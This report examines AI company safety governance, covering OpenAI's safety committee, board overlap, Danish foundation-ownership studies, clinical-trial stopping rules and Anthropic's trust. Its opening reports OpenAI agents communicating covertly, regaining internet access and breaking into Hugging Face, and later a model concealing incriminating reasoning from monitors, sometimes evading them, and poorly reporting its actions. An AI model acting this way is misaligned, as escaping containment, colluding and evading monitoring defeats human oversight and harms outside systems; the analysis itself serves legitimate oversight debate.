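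After his testimony, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities internally with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had started leaving each other messages in a shared software service on 12 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. The agents overloaded the service in early July, and OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board. Within days the agents had rebuilt the message board, regained access to the internet and got into Hugging Face.

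OpenAI's staff made several decisions that look like safety decisions in the sense of the 2025 agreements. Not For Private Gain points to two: on 27 June, responders linked suspicious agent activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required", and on 7 July the company resumed testing after the repair. It is unknown whether anyone told the SSC about either. The leaders handling the outage could hardly have given the committee a full account, because they didn't have one themselves.

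The record is better for the period after OpenAI discovered the cause. On 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' part in the attack, it wrote that it was regularly briefing the SSC on new infrastructure controls and their impact. In an early version of the post, OpenAI also described its review of the incident as taking place "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and a spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2026). In an update on 28 July, OpenAI promised to take the completed review to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group.

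By September, OpenAI had removed the sentence about oversight from the post. That sentence had introduced a promise to publish a technical report, and OpenAI linked to the report's findings at the top of the post once they were published, so the removal may have been routine editing. The statements show that OpenAI informed the committee about the controls and gave it some part in reviewing the incident. OpenAI does not say in them that the committee made any decision, including whether to restart testing.

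The committee's clearest power, the right to halt releases, could not have prevented the incident, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Only the committee's wider and less certain authority over development could have helped.

OpenAI then announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, its next major model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until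 28 August.

OpenAI presents these pauses as its own choices and does not mention the SSC in either post. The record does not show whether the committee ordered the pauses, reviewed them, or heard about them only afterwards. Under the new monitoring system, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A committee of part-time directors could not act that quickly, so it would be unreasonable to expect it to order every stop. But restarting the largest run was a slower decision, with time for a meeting, and OpenAI describes no role for the committee in that either.

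One would most expect the committee to have a role in the release of GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI designated it the first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote that it believed its safeguards were sufficient for release, and released the model two days later.

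Astra also involved a trade-off. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model stayed within its authorised limits better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misconduct. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes could. Sensible people could disagree about whether this trade-off is acceptable, and the directors who decide may not take revenue into account.

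OpenAI does not mention the SSC in its 1 September post or its safety overview. The committee may well have reviewed Astra, since Kolter described a final review as part of the normal process, and it would be strange if the committee's approval right did not cover the company's most dangerous release. But this is an inference, because neither announcement describes a review or gives a result.

Even a diligent SSC review would have had to judge whether safeguards were adequate using criteria that managers were still writing. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI last updated the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and had planned to update it again before any model reached Critical. When Astra reached Critical, the framework still contained no specific safeguards for that level. OpenAI worked them out over the summer and said on 18 August that it would revise the framework to include them.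 Not For Private Gain calls this improvisation, which seems fair, though the company also delayed the model while it did the work.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In a statement to journalists, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, head of safety systems Saachi Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) also says the company chose not to release it. Jain is a manager, and she did not attribute the decision to the committee in the statement ITPro quotes. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for what he calls a "seemingly unilateral" decision, but objects to a private company having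 sole charge of it.

This silence could have an innocent explanation. Companies seldom publish what their board committees discuss, and managers who expect the SSC to refuse a model may withdraw it first, in which case the committee would have influenced the decision without voting. But a passive committee would leave the same public record. OpenAI could show which explanation is right by publishing the dates and reasons for the two delays Kolter mentioned, and by stating whether the committee approved Astra.

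### Nine directors on both boards

In September 2026, the Foundation had ten directors. Nine of them, including Altman but not Kolter, also sat on the company's board. In July, OpenAI had added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards. It had not named a second Foundation-only director, and the deadline for doing so was about a month away.

Critics argue that this makes the Foundation's control meaningless. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The voting arithmetic supports his worry. If the Foundation's ten directors decide by simple majority, removing a company director takes six votes, at least five of which must come from people who serve with that director on the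 company's board. That minimum falls to four once a second director serves only the Foundation.

The SSC may have the same problem. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who joined Kolter on the committee in 2024, all sat on both boards in September 2026. If the committee's membership has not changed, Kolter is the only one of its four members without a second duty to the company.

A Foundation board full of shared directors has the advantage of knowing far more about the business than a board of outsiders would, because shared directors attend the company's meetings and see its papers. The conflict between their two roles should also disappear on safety questions, at least in law, because the mission comes first on both boards. The overlap does the most damage before that rule applies, when the same nine people decide whether a question is about safety. It also makes directors less likely to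 look for faults in a decision they have already approved in their other role.

OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked what safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence. Its commitments to California come closest to an answer. They require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, and a majority of the company's directors to be independent of management. In September, Altman was the only manager on the company's board. But that board itself judges whether directors' outside interests compromise their independence, and the company's chief compliance officer helps deliver the training.

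A more practical and perhaps better complaint concerns staffing. The SSC's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, for grant-making and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

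The Foundation could fix any shortage of staff for its safety committee. Under the California agreement, the company must supply the staff, technology and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A shortage would therefore suggest that the Foundation has not asked for staff, which is harder to excuse than a refusal by the company. Company employees may already check managers' evidence for the committee, but they would then report to the managers whose evidence they check.

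Although Not For Private Gain is a critic of OpenAI, its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) described the final terms as "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, mainly because of the mission-only rule for safety decisions. In its September 2026 audit of the 20 commitments, the group rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliant on another eight. It judged three potentially breached, including the mission-only rule and the duty to provide resources, and found none definitely broken. The eight presumptions cover matters such as the SSC's contract and its chair's access to meetings, where outsiders have almost nothing to check.

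### What a stock exchange listing would change

OpenAI has taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public by confidentially submitting a draft prospectus, as *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reported in June. The company said in a statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*, that it had not decided on the timing and that it "may be a while". By August its chief financial officer was telling employees to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner, according to a CNBC report that Not For Private Gain cites.

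A public listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation would still appoint the directors through its Class N stock, however many ordinary shares the public bought. If the new share structure gave public investors a vote on directors, the Foundation would generally have to approve it. Most of the people voting on that approval would also be directors of the company seeking the listing. Any amendment that materially weakened the Class N rights would also require 21 days' notice to California.

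The SSC is less secure than the Foundation in one respect, because its approval right rests on a contract between the company and the Foundation. The two parties could presumably amend it without asking shareholders, provided they told the attorney general. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the contract will stay unchanged if the company goes public.

A public listing would also make the stop power more expensive to use, because halting a major release could wipe billions off OpenAI's value in a day. The Foundation funds its grants from its stake in the company, which at its present size would expose it to close to a quarter of the loss. The committee is not allowed to consider that loss. But a listing would probably force OpenAI to describe the SSC's powers to investors in some detail, since they would need to know about the risk that the committee could block the company's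 main product for reasons unrelated to profit.

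## Where oversight ends and management begins

A committee that can halt a release, as OpenAI's can, has to understand the work well enough to decide when to do so. Members who help run that work end up judging their own decisions, but members who stay out of daily decisions, as Anthropic's trustees do, may be unable to tell a sound decision from a reckless one.

Suppose a committee thinks a model's protections against use by hackers are too weak. It could block the release until an outside team has tried and failed to get past them, or it could tell the engineers to build a particular filter. Prescribing the filter might be quicker, and the committee might be right about it. But if hackers get past the filter, the committee has to investigate the failure of something it designed, and the managers can reasonably answer that they did as they were told.

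The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen described the line between oversight and management in 1983. In their terms, decision management is proposing a course of action and carrying it out, while decision control is approving the proposal beforehand and checking the results afterwards. They argued that organisations suffer less from self-serving managers when different people do the two jobs.

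Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, suggest why the separation might work. Managers have fewer chances to lobby overseers they seldom meet. Overseers with an organisation of their own may identify with its goals instead of the company's, and they are less prone to overconfidence about plans they did not help make. But distance helps only up to a point, and Hansmann and Thomsen note that a Danish company would be unlikely to do well under a board that lived and met in Tahiti.

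### Keeping overseers out of the work

The most familiar device is a list of reserved matters, which are decisions that need the overseers' consent. Managers still write each proposal, and the overseers can only accept or refuse it. If the list covered every "significant" safety decision, the overseers would be in meetings every week and would soon be helping to write the proposals they were supposed to judge. But managers can arrange their plans to fall outside a narrow list. For example, if only a "release" needs consent, a company could avoid asking for it by giving the model to 200 large customers as a "preview".

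Another method is to fix a threshold in advance, such as a test result above which a model needs stronger safeguards. People choose the threshold before they know which product it will delay, so they have less reason to adjust it to suit a product. The overseers then only have to check whether the model has reached it. This method fails if managers can rewrite the threshold as a model approaches it, or if nobody has decided what should happen once a model reaches it, as was the case at OpenAI when Astra reached the Critical level.

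Overseers can also approve policies and leave individual projects to managers. A board might require four weeks of outside testing for every new model and let managers choose the testers and organise the work. This suits a company that makes hundreds of similar decisions a year, since overseers can check a sample afterwards. Frontier AI companies make far fewer major releases, and any one may carry a risk that nobody considered when writing the policy. A committee that approved only the policy would give up the most important decisions, those about individual releases. OpenAI's committee therefore has good reason to review individual models, even though this takes it closer to management.

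With their own staff, part-time overseers can check managers' evidence without relying on the managers' employees. The staff's role also needs limits, because a permanent office with its own experts can easily become a second management team that redoes the first one's work.

### Managerial distance in Danish companies

Hansmann, who teaches law at Yale, and Thomsen, who studies corporate governance at Copenhagen Business School, looked for evidence on how much distance overseers should keep from managers. They studied companies in Denmark, where many founders left their companies to industrial foundations. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in a company, much as the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. These foundations control about a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping line Maersk.

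Standard economic theory predicts that companies owned by foundations will be badly run. In most of the foundations, directors choose their own successors, and no outsider can remove them except a regulator in extreme cases. They earn fixed fees, about $13,600 a year on average, however well the company does. Yet earlier studies had found foundation-owned companies roughly as profitable as others. Hansmann and Thomsen suspected that some did much better than the rest because of managerial distance, the degree to which the people who control a company are separate from those who manage it.

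The later version of their study, Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, covers 110 companies between 2003 and 2008. All of them exceeded a modest minimum for staff, assets or sales, and in all of them the foundation held more than half the votes. A company scored one point for each of these features:

- No more than two of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board.
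- Outside investors own some of the shares privately.
- Some of the shares trade on a stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation and the company have different addresses.
- The foundation's charter gives it a general charitable purpose.

A company can score for either private or listed outside shares, but not both, so the maximum score is five. The 2018 version calls the total a "Foundation Governance Index", but it differs only slightly from the 2013 version's measure of managerial distance. Some of the features fit the idea of distance only loosely. Charity, for instance, is included because directors who want money to give away will press the company for profits.

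Companies with higher scores were more profitable. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets (profit before interest and tax, as a share of everything the company owns) about 1.1 percentage points higher, after controlling for company size, age, industry and year. This is a large association, since the average return was only 5.0%. Companies with higher scores also changed their chief executives more often. The odds of a change in a given year were about 1.6 times as high for each extra point, and the link appeared stronger when profits were poor. Hansmann and Thomsen could not tell dismissals from retirements, but the pattern is what one would expect if distant overseers found it easier to remove a weak manager.

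The figures for overlap between the two boards bear most directly on AI companies.

| Foundation directors who also help run or direct the company | Share of observations | Average return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.5% |
| Up to 25% | 16% | 9.4% |
| 25% to 50% | 17% | 4.5% |
| 50% to 75% | 18% | 3.9% |
| 75% to under 100% | 3% | 4.5% |
| All | 39% | 4.0% |

On a typical foundation board of six, an overlap of up to 25% means one shared director. Hansmann and Thomsen conjecture that a small overlap keeps a foundation's board informed while leaving it independent. The OpenAI Foundation, with nine of its ten directors on the company's board in September 2026, was far above that level. The poor result for complete separation is less certain, because it rests on 7% of the observations, or about eight companies.

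### What the Danish figures can't settle

Causation could run the other way. A profitable company can more easily list its shares and pay for separate offices, and its profits may let the foundation buy a second business. Hansmann and Thomsen tested this by scoring the companies that had enough data for 1998. The 1998 scores predicted returns in 2003–2008, while 1998 profits did not predict higher scores later. This is decent evidence against reverse causation, though profits vary from year to year and using several years of them might have changed the result.

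The association almost disappeared when Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company with itself over time, but most companies barely changed their governance in those five years, so the test had little change to measure. A more serious problem is that the study cannot show which features matter. When they entered all six separately, none, including separation of the boards, was significant at the usual 5% level.

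Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, used an international sample and found that foundation-owned companies were more profitable if they were not listed. This further complicates the result, because the Danish study gave companies a point for being listed. Schröder and Thomsen disclose funding from several foundations that own companies, and Thomsen has received money from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Their results may still be right, but independent replication would be useful.

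The Danish evidence on separate staff is mixed. In the 2018 version, companies earned about 2.8 percentage points less on their assets if the foundation had its own full-time chief executive. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that someone who works on a company's affairs all day may come to identify with it. But in the 2013 version, a separate chief executive made no difference.

None of this measures safety, and the theory behind the study gives a reason to doubt that the result applies to safety. Hansmann and Thomsen think distant directors behave like "virtual owners", who concentrate on the company's profit. Profit is easy to follow from a distance, because accountants report it every year and a stock exchange may put a price on it every day. A safety overseer has no comparable figure. Distance might therefore make directors focus more on profit, which directors with a safety mandate are supposed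 to set aside. But distance could help if it leads directors to adopt the goals of their own organisation, and its goal is safety.

IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored about eight percentage points higher than other companies on environmental, social and governance ratings. But the study did not compare distant foundations with close ones.

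Denmark's foundation-owned banks, which Hansmann and Thomsen left out of their sample, offer more direct evidence about risk. The law used to require more than half of a bank foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board. Some of these banks failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed weak monitoring by the foundations. Of 17 savings associations that had converted to this structure since 1988, only six survived to 2009. The Danish parliament dropped the requirement in 2011, and a later rule for industrial foundations discourages majority overlap but allows it if the foundation explains why. The episode fits the view that people are poor judges of risks they have taken themselves, but it is only one crisis, and banks with every kind of owner failed in it.

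### Novo Nordisk's foundation moves closer

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, one of the best-known Danish foundations, deliberately reduced its distance from Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation holds most of the votes in the company, which had fallen behind its American rival Eli Lilly, seen its shares slump and replaced its chief executive. At about the same time, according to Fortune (2025), Lars Rebien Sørensen, who headed the foundation and had once led the company, joined the company's board as an observer and expected to become a full director the following year.

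The board and the foundation then disagreed about how much of the board to replace. The directors wanted to add a few people with new skills while maintaining continuity, but the foundation wanted what Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors* calls "a more extensive reconfiguration". Bloomberg's *Novo Chairman to Step Down in Board Rift Over Pace of Change* (2025) describes the disagreement as one about speed, and it did not concern the safety of the company's drugs.

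The two sides failed to agree, so the foundation's votes decided the matter. On 21 October the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, would leave along with the vice chair and five independent directors. Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave* (2025) lists the five who stayed. Four were directors elected by employees, and the other was Kasim Kutay, who runs the foundation's investment company. Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair at a meeting on 14 November (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

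The change took 24 days from the announcement. A controlling foundation can act that quickly when it has a majority of the votes and candidates ready. Anthropic's trustees have filled seats much more slowly. The threat of such a vote probably gives a foundation influence even in years without one.

The foundation's head now chairs the company, so if the new strategy fails, the foundation's board will have to judge a plan that its own leader helped to direct. This may not change the company's score on Hansmann and Thomsen's measure, because one more shared director affects the score only if the total rises above two. But the measure counts the chair the same as any other shared director, even though a chair usually sets the agenda and speaks for the board.

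The foundation still had a case for what it did, because an owner that did nothing while a company declined, for fear of becoming too involved, would be a poor overseer. A foundation can reasonably step in during a crisis if it plans when to step back. Otherwise, temporary management can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### Committees that watch clinical trials

Medical researchers separate oversight from management more precisely. When a company tests a drug, it often appoints a data monitoring committee of outside experts, who review the results as they accumulate. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires one only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give informed consent. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) explains that the committee works independently of the company that sets it up.

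Most large drug trials are blinded, meaning patients and their doctors do not know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo or the standard treatment. The people running the trial are normally blinded too, because early results might tempt them to change whom they recruit or how they measure success. The committee sees unblinded results, including deaths and side effects in each group, so it can notice that a drug is killing people before the managers can.

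The committee then recommends that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision, though it would struggle to explain to regulators why it had ignored a warning about deaths. The committee does not recruit patients or run the trial. The sponsor can delegate some decisions about design and conduct to a separate steering committee, an arrangement that older FDA guidance describes as common.

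FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft with non-binding recommendations, updates that guidance. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the draft puts more emphasis on judging safety data alongside evidence of whether the drug works. A side effect that would rule out a headache pill may be tolerable in a drug that prevents deaths from cancer.

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release on its own authority, but it depends on managers for most of what it knows. A trial committee sees the evidence before managers do, though it can only advise.

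### How a stopping boundary works

Every time a committee looks at the data, chance may produce a difference between the groups that resembles a real effect. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none. If they look four times and apply the usual test each time, that risk rises to about 13%. So they set a stopping boundary before the trial begins, which fixes how strong the evidence must be at each look.

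The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming devised one of the most widely used boundaries. It is very demanding early on, when there are few data, and relaxes as the trial proceeds. For four equally spaced looks and an overall risk of 5%, the boundary at look *k* is

2.024 × √(4 ÷ *k*)

The committee compares this number with a test statistic, the difference between the groups divided by the typical size of a difference due to chance alone. The value 2.024 keeps the risk over all four looks at 5%.

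In an invented trial of 800 patients, half get a new drug and half get standard care. At every analysis of the data, 30% of the patients on standard care have died, compared with 20% of those on the drug.

| Look | Patients in each group | Deaths, standard care | Deaths, new drug | Test statistic | Boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 20 | 1.63 | 4.05 | Continue |
| 2 | 200 | 60 | 40 | 2.31 | 2.86 | Continue |
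| 3 | 300 | 90 | 60 | 2.83 | 2.34 | Stop |
| 4 | 400 | – | – | – | 2.02 | Not needed |

At the second look, the difference in death rates is 0.10 and the average rate is 0.25. The typical difference due to chance is √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 200), or about 0.043, and 0.10 divided by that gives 2.31. A researcher who had planned a single test would declare success at 1.96. The committee continues because it planned several tests, each of which could give a false positive, so it needs a higher value to stop. At the third look, the difference in death rates is the same, but there are more patients, so the result crosses the boundary.

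With 30 deaths under standard care, stopping at the first look would have required seven or fewer in the drug group. Even when the evidence crosses the boundary, the committee has to decide what to recommend. It may want to know, for example, whether the drug's side effects get worse with time. Committees often accept weaker evidence for stopping when the drug appears to be doing harm, because more patients would die while they waited for certainty.

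### Why AI thresholds are harder to use

A capability threshold in an AI company's safety framework has the same purpose as a stopping boundary in a clinical trial, since an overseer can enforce it without having designed the model or the tests. The resemblance ends there, because oversight of an AI company lacks three things that a trial committee takes for granted.

AI evaluators have no agreed statistic comparable to a hospital's count of patient deaths. Two teams testing the same model may get different scores, because the score depends on the tools they give the model and how many attempts they allow. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 30% of single attempts. In five independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. With a threshold of 50%, the model would count as safe under one procedure and dangerous under the other. OpenAI's Critical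 level describes in words what a model can do, so someone also has to judge which test results meet it.

AI companies also measure the outcome less directly than drug researchers do. Researchers running a trial can count the deaths they hope to prevent, while an AI company must infer the risk of a disaster from simulated tasks and has no comparison group to show how much harm would have happened anyway. Drug researchers assume that a drug makes no difference until the data show otherwise. OpenAI was more cautious with Astra, acting because it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. That seems the right approach to a serious danger, but without an agreed statistic, nobody can say how much evidence would be enough to rule out that level of ability.

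Finally, AI testing has no last look. The O'Brien-Fleming formula for four looks works because the trial ends after 800 patients. Later statistical methods let committees add or move looks, but they still need a planned total amount of data. A company tests an AI model during training, before release and afterwards, when users may connect it to tools that did not exist during earlier tests. Because the number of tests is unknown and the system keeps changing, no one can spread a 5% risk of error across them.

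A developer could still borrow some of the discipline of a trial. Before testing, it could fix the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the result that would require a pause. It could also give the overseers the results before the managers responsible for the launch see them. These steps would make it harder to choose a convenient test afterwards, but they would not give the overseers a known error rate. An AI safety committee therefore has to examine how managers ran the tests, ask for different ones and argue about what the results mean, which brings it closer to management than a trial committee normally needs to be.

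## Appointing overseers who are free of commercial and political pressure

An AI safety committee has to question managers' tests and dispute the results with them, so it needs members who do not stand to lose by disagreeing. Overseers who hope for another term, own shares in the company or want a job there have a reason not to challenge a doubtful decision. Good terms of appointment can remove some of these reasons before a dispute begins.

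### What the terms of appointment protect against

Nomination can matter more than the final vote, because electors can choose only from the nominated candidates. If the chief executive suggests every candidate, even independent electors will choose people the chief executive likes.

A right of consent lets managers keep out incompetent or extreme candidates, but also anyone known for saying no. That is the risk with the Anthropic director who needs the nominating committee's consent. Anthropic's trustees have more freedom when they choose new trustees. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they must consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views, which implies that the trustees can appoint someone over an objection. In practice, a strong objection probably ends most candidacies, since few people want to join a supervisory body against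 the wishes of the person it supervises.

A long term gives overseers time to learn the job and less reason to worry about renewal, but only if nobody can cut it short. The usual compromise allows removal for listed causes, such as a crime, incapacity or persistent absence, and leaves the decision to someone other than the managers. "Poor judgement" would be a bad ground for removal, because it could cover a vote to delay a model.

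An unpaid oversight post suits people who are rich or whose employers give them the time, but a very generous fee gives overseers a reason to protect their positions. When Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke had joined its trustees, it said that they are paid only for their time and service, hold no equity and take no share of profits. The announcement does not state the fee.

A ban on owning the company's shares can easily be too narrow. A trustee with no Anthropic stock could still own shares in Amazon, which has a large stake in the company, or in a competitor that would gain if Anthropic delayed a model. A thorough rule would cover major investors, suppliers and rivals. It would also have to exempt broad index funds, or almost nobody with a pension could serve once the company was listed.

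Rules on past employment keep people from judging their own work or that of recent colleagues. Nasdaq, for example, does not count a director as independent if the company employed her in the past three years. Cooling-off rules make overseers wait a year or two after leaving their post before taking a job with the company. Otherwise, a trustee could be supervising managers while hoping that they will hire her. Both rules shrink the pool of candidates, because few people understand frontier AI well without having worked for a developer, advised one or taken its money.

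### Owners, sitting members or outside institutions

When owners appoint the overseers, they can replace bad ones quickly, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025. This works well if the owners want what the mandate requires. But investors in an AI company usually want a return, and a safety mandate exists partly to limit what managers do to earn it.

The members of a self-perpetuating body choose their own successors, so the company's owners have no say in appointments. Anthropic's lawyers compared the Trust in this respect to the board of a nonprofit hospital. A weakness of this method is that people tend to choose people they know. In December 2023, TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that at least two of the first trustees had connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The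 article also described Anthropic's leaders as close to the movement.

A shared outlook is different from a financial conflict. It may even help, because trustees who worry about the same dangers as the founders will probably take the mandate seriously. But they are also less likely to notice when an assumption they share with the founders is wrong. Anthropic picked the first trustees, so they were almost certainly familiar with the company's way of thinking.

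Outside institutions could appoint the overseers instead. A court, a scientific academy and a group of universities might each fill one seat, which would stop the company or any single faction from choosing a majority. But these institutions may know little about AI, treat the appointment as a favour to a distinguished colleague, or depend on the company for research money. They would also suffer few consequences if they chose badly. The arrangement seems most useful for some of the seats, with sitting members choosing who fills the rest to preserve expertise.

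### How long a hostile appointer needs to gain three of five seats

Suppose an oversight body has five members and decides by majority. Someone who wants to neutralise it gains control of all future appointments but cannot remove sitting members. How soon this person can fill three seats depends on how long members' terms last and whether they all end together.

| Terms | When seats come up | Time needed to gain three seats | Longest wait to replace one bad member |
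|---|---|---|---|
| One year, ending together | All five every year | Up to 12 months | 12 months |
| One year, evenly spread | One every 2.4 months | About 5 to 7 months | 12 months |
| Five years, ending together | All five every five years | Up to 60 months | 60 months |
| Five years, staggered | One every year | 24 to 36 months | 60 months |

On a five-member board with staggered five-year terms, the first seat comes up within 12 months and the next two follow a year apart, so a hostile appointer who relied on expiries alone would need 24 to 36 months to gain a majority. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has this structure. Long terms that end together offer much less certain protection, because an appointer who arrives just before they expire can fill all five seats at once. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so gaining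 a majority of four seats through expiries alone would take six to eight years.

Resignations weaken the protection that staggered terms provide. If two members with years left to serve resign, a hostile appointer fills their seats immediately and needs only one more seat for a majority, which may open within months. An appointer with the power to remove members without cause would not have to wait for seats to open.

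Long staggered terms also protect a bad majority. If three of five members stopped doing their job, a well-meaning appointer could restore a sound majority by replacing just one of them, but might have to wait up to three years if the two sound members' terms ended first. An AI company can change a lot in that time. Anthropic grew from about 300 employees in late 2023, according to TheWrap, to about 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to thezvi. A trustee who had started a five-year term in 2023 would still have two years left, whether or not she was any good at overseeing a company of that size. Making the term non-renewable would at least stop her from trying to please whoever decided on reappointment.

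Anthropic chose one-year terms for its trustees because it wanted their peers to re-evaluate them often, according to the Harvard post. The trustees fill their own vacancies, so an outsider cannot gain a majority just by waiting for three terms to expire. Short terms are riskiest for trustees who dissent. In a full Trust, if three of the five trustees agreed with management and two did not, the three could decline to renew the other two within a year. With staggered five-year terms, the last dissenter might stay for nearly five years.

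If a renewal counts as an appointment, the company's directors and chief executive may also have a chance to comment on each trustee every year. Outsiders cannot check this without the agreement that governs the Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pre-listing analysis of the company's charter, reports that the agreement was not public on 7 October 2026. Two weeks later, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed. The grounds for removing a trustee were therefore also unknown. The charter also refers to a separate voting agreement, which loops thinks could bind the trustees in their choice of directors.

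### Anthropic's trustees from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic picked five trustees in 2023. Jason Matheny ran the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl ran the global health charity Evidence Action, and Neil Buddy Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make advanced AI act in line with human interests. Zach Robinson came from the effective altruism movement and later headed its main organising body. Shah, who chairs the Trust, was the only one of the five still serving in October 2026.

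| Date | Change | Trustees in office afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic picks the first trustees | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

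The later appointments brought in more people with government experience. Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, according to Anthropic's announcement of his appointment. Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, advises the US government through a group of scientists called JASON (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

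Later trustees have come from a wider circle than the first five, so the fear that a self-perpetuating body would keep recruiting from one movement has not come true. However, Anthropic's prospectus describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, and none of the four in office in October 2026 had made a career in it. Christiano had, and the Trust had gone two and a half years without replacing him with another AI safety specialist.

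The number of trustees is more worrying. The Trust has had fewer than five since December 2023, and for long periods it had three. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic planned to add a fifth, but Cuéllar's departure the next month left two seats to fill. The four directors attributed to the Trust (Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) all joined Anthropic's board when the Trust had only three trustees, so two people could have chosen each director unless the Trust requires more than a simple majority.

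The trustees have also been slow to fill a vacancy on the company's board. Kreps resigned in May 2026, a month after Narasimhan's arrival had given the Trust's directors their majority. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October. The vacancy left the Trust with three of the board's six members, so its directors no longer had a majority, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

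Matheny's departure shows that conflicts can arise without a financial stake. An update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that he left to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. The decision was cautious, but it's hard to see a consistent rule behind it. Fontaine runs a think tank that works on national security policy, and Cuéllar headed another, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, for most of his time as a trustee. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as RAND's extensive contract work for the US government, but Anthropic has not given one.

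### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar became a trustee on 21 January 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the announcement that he would leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford University to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme. On 4 August, after he had been a trustee for a little over six months, Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments.

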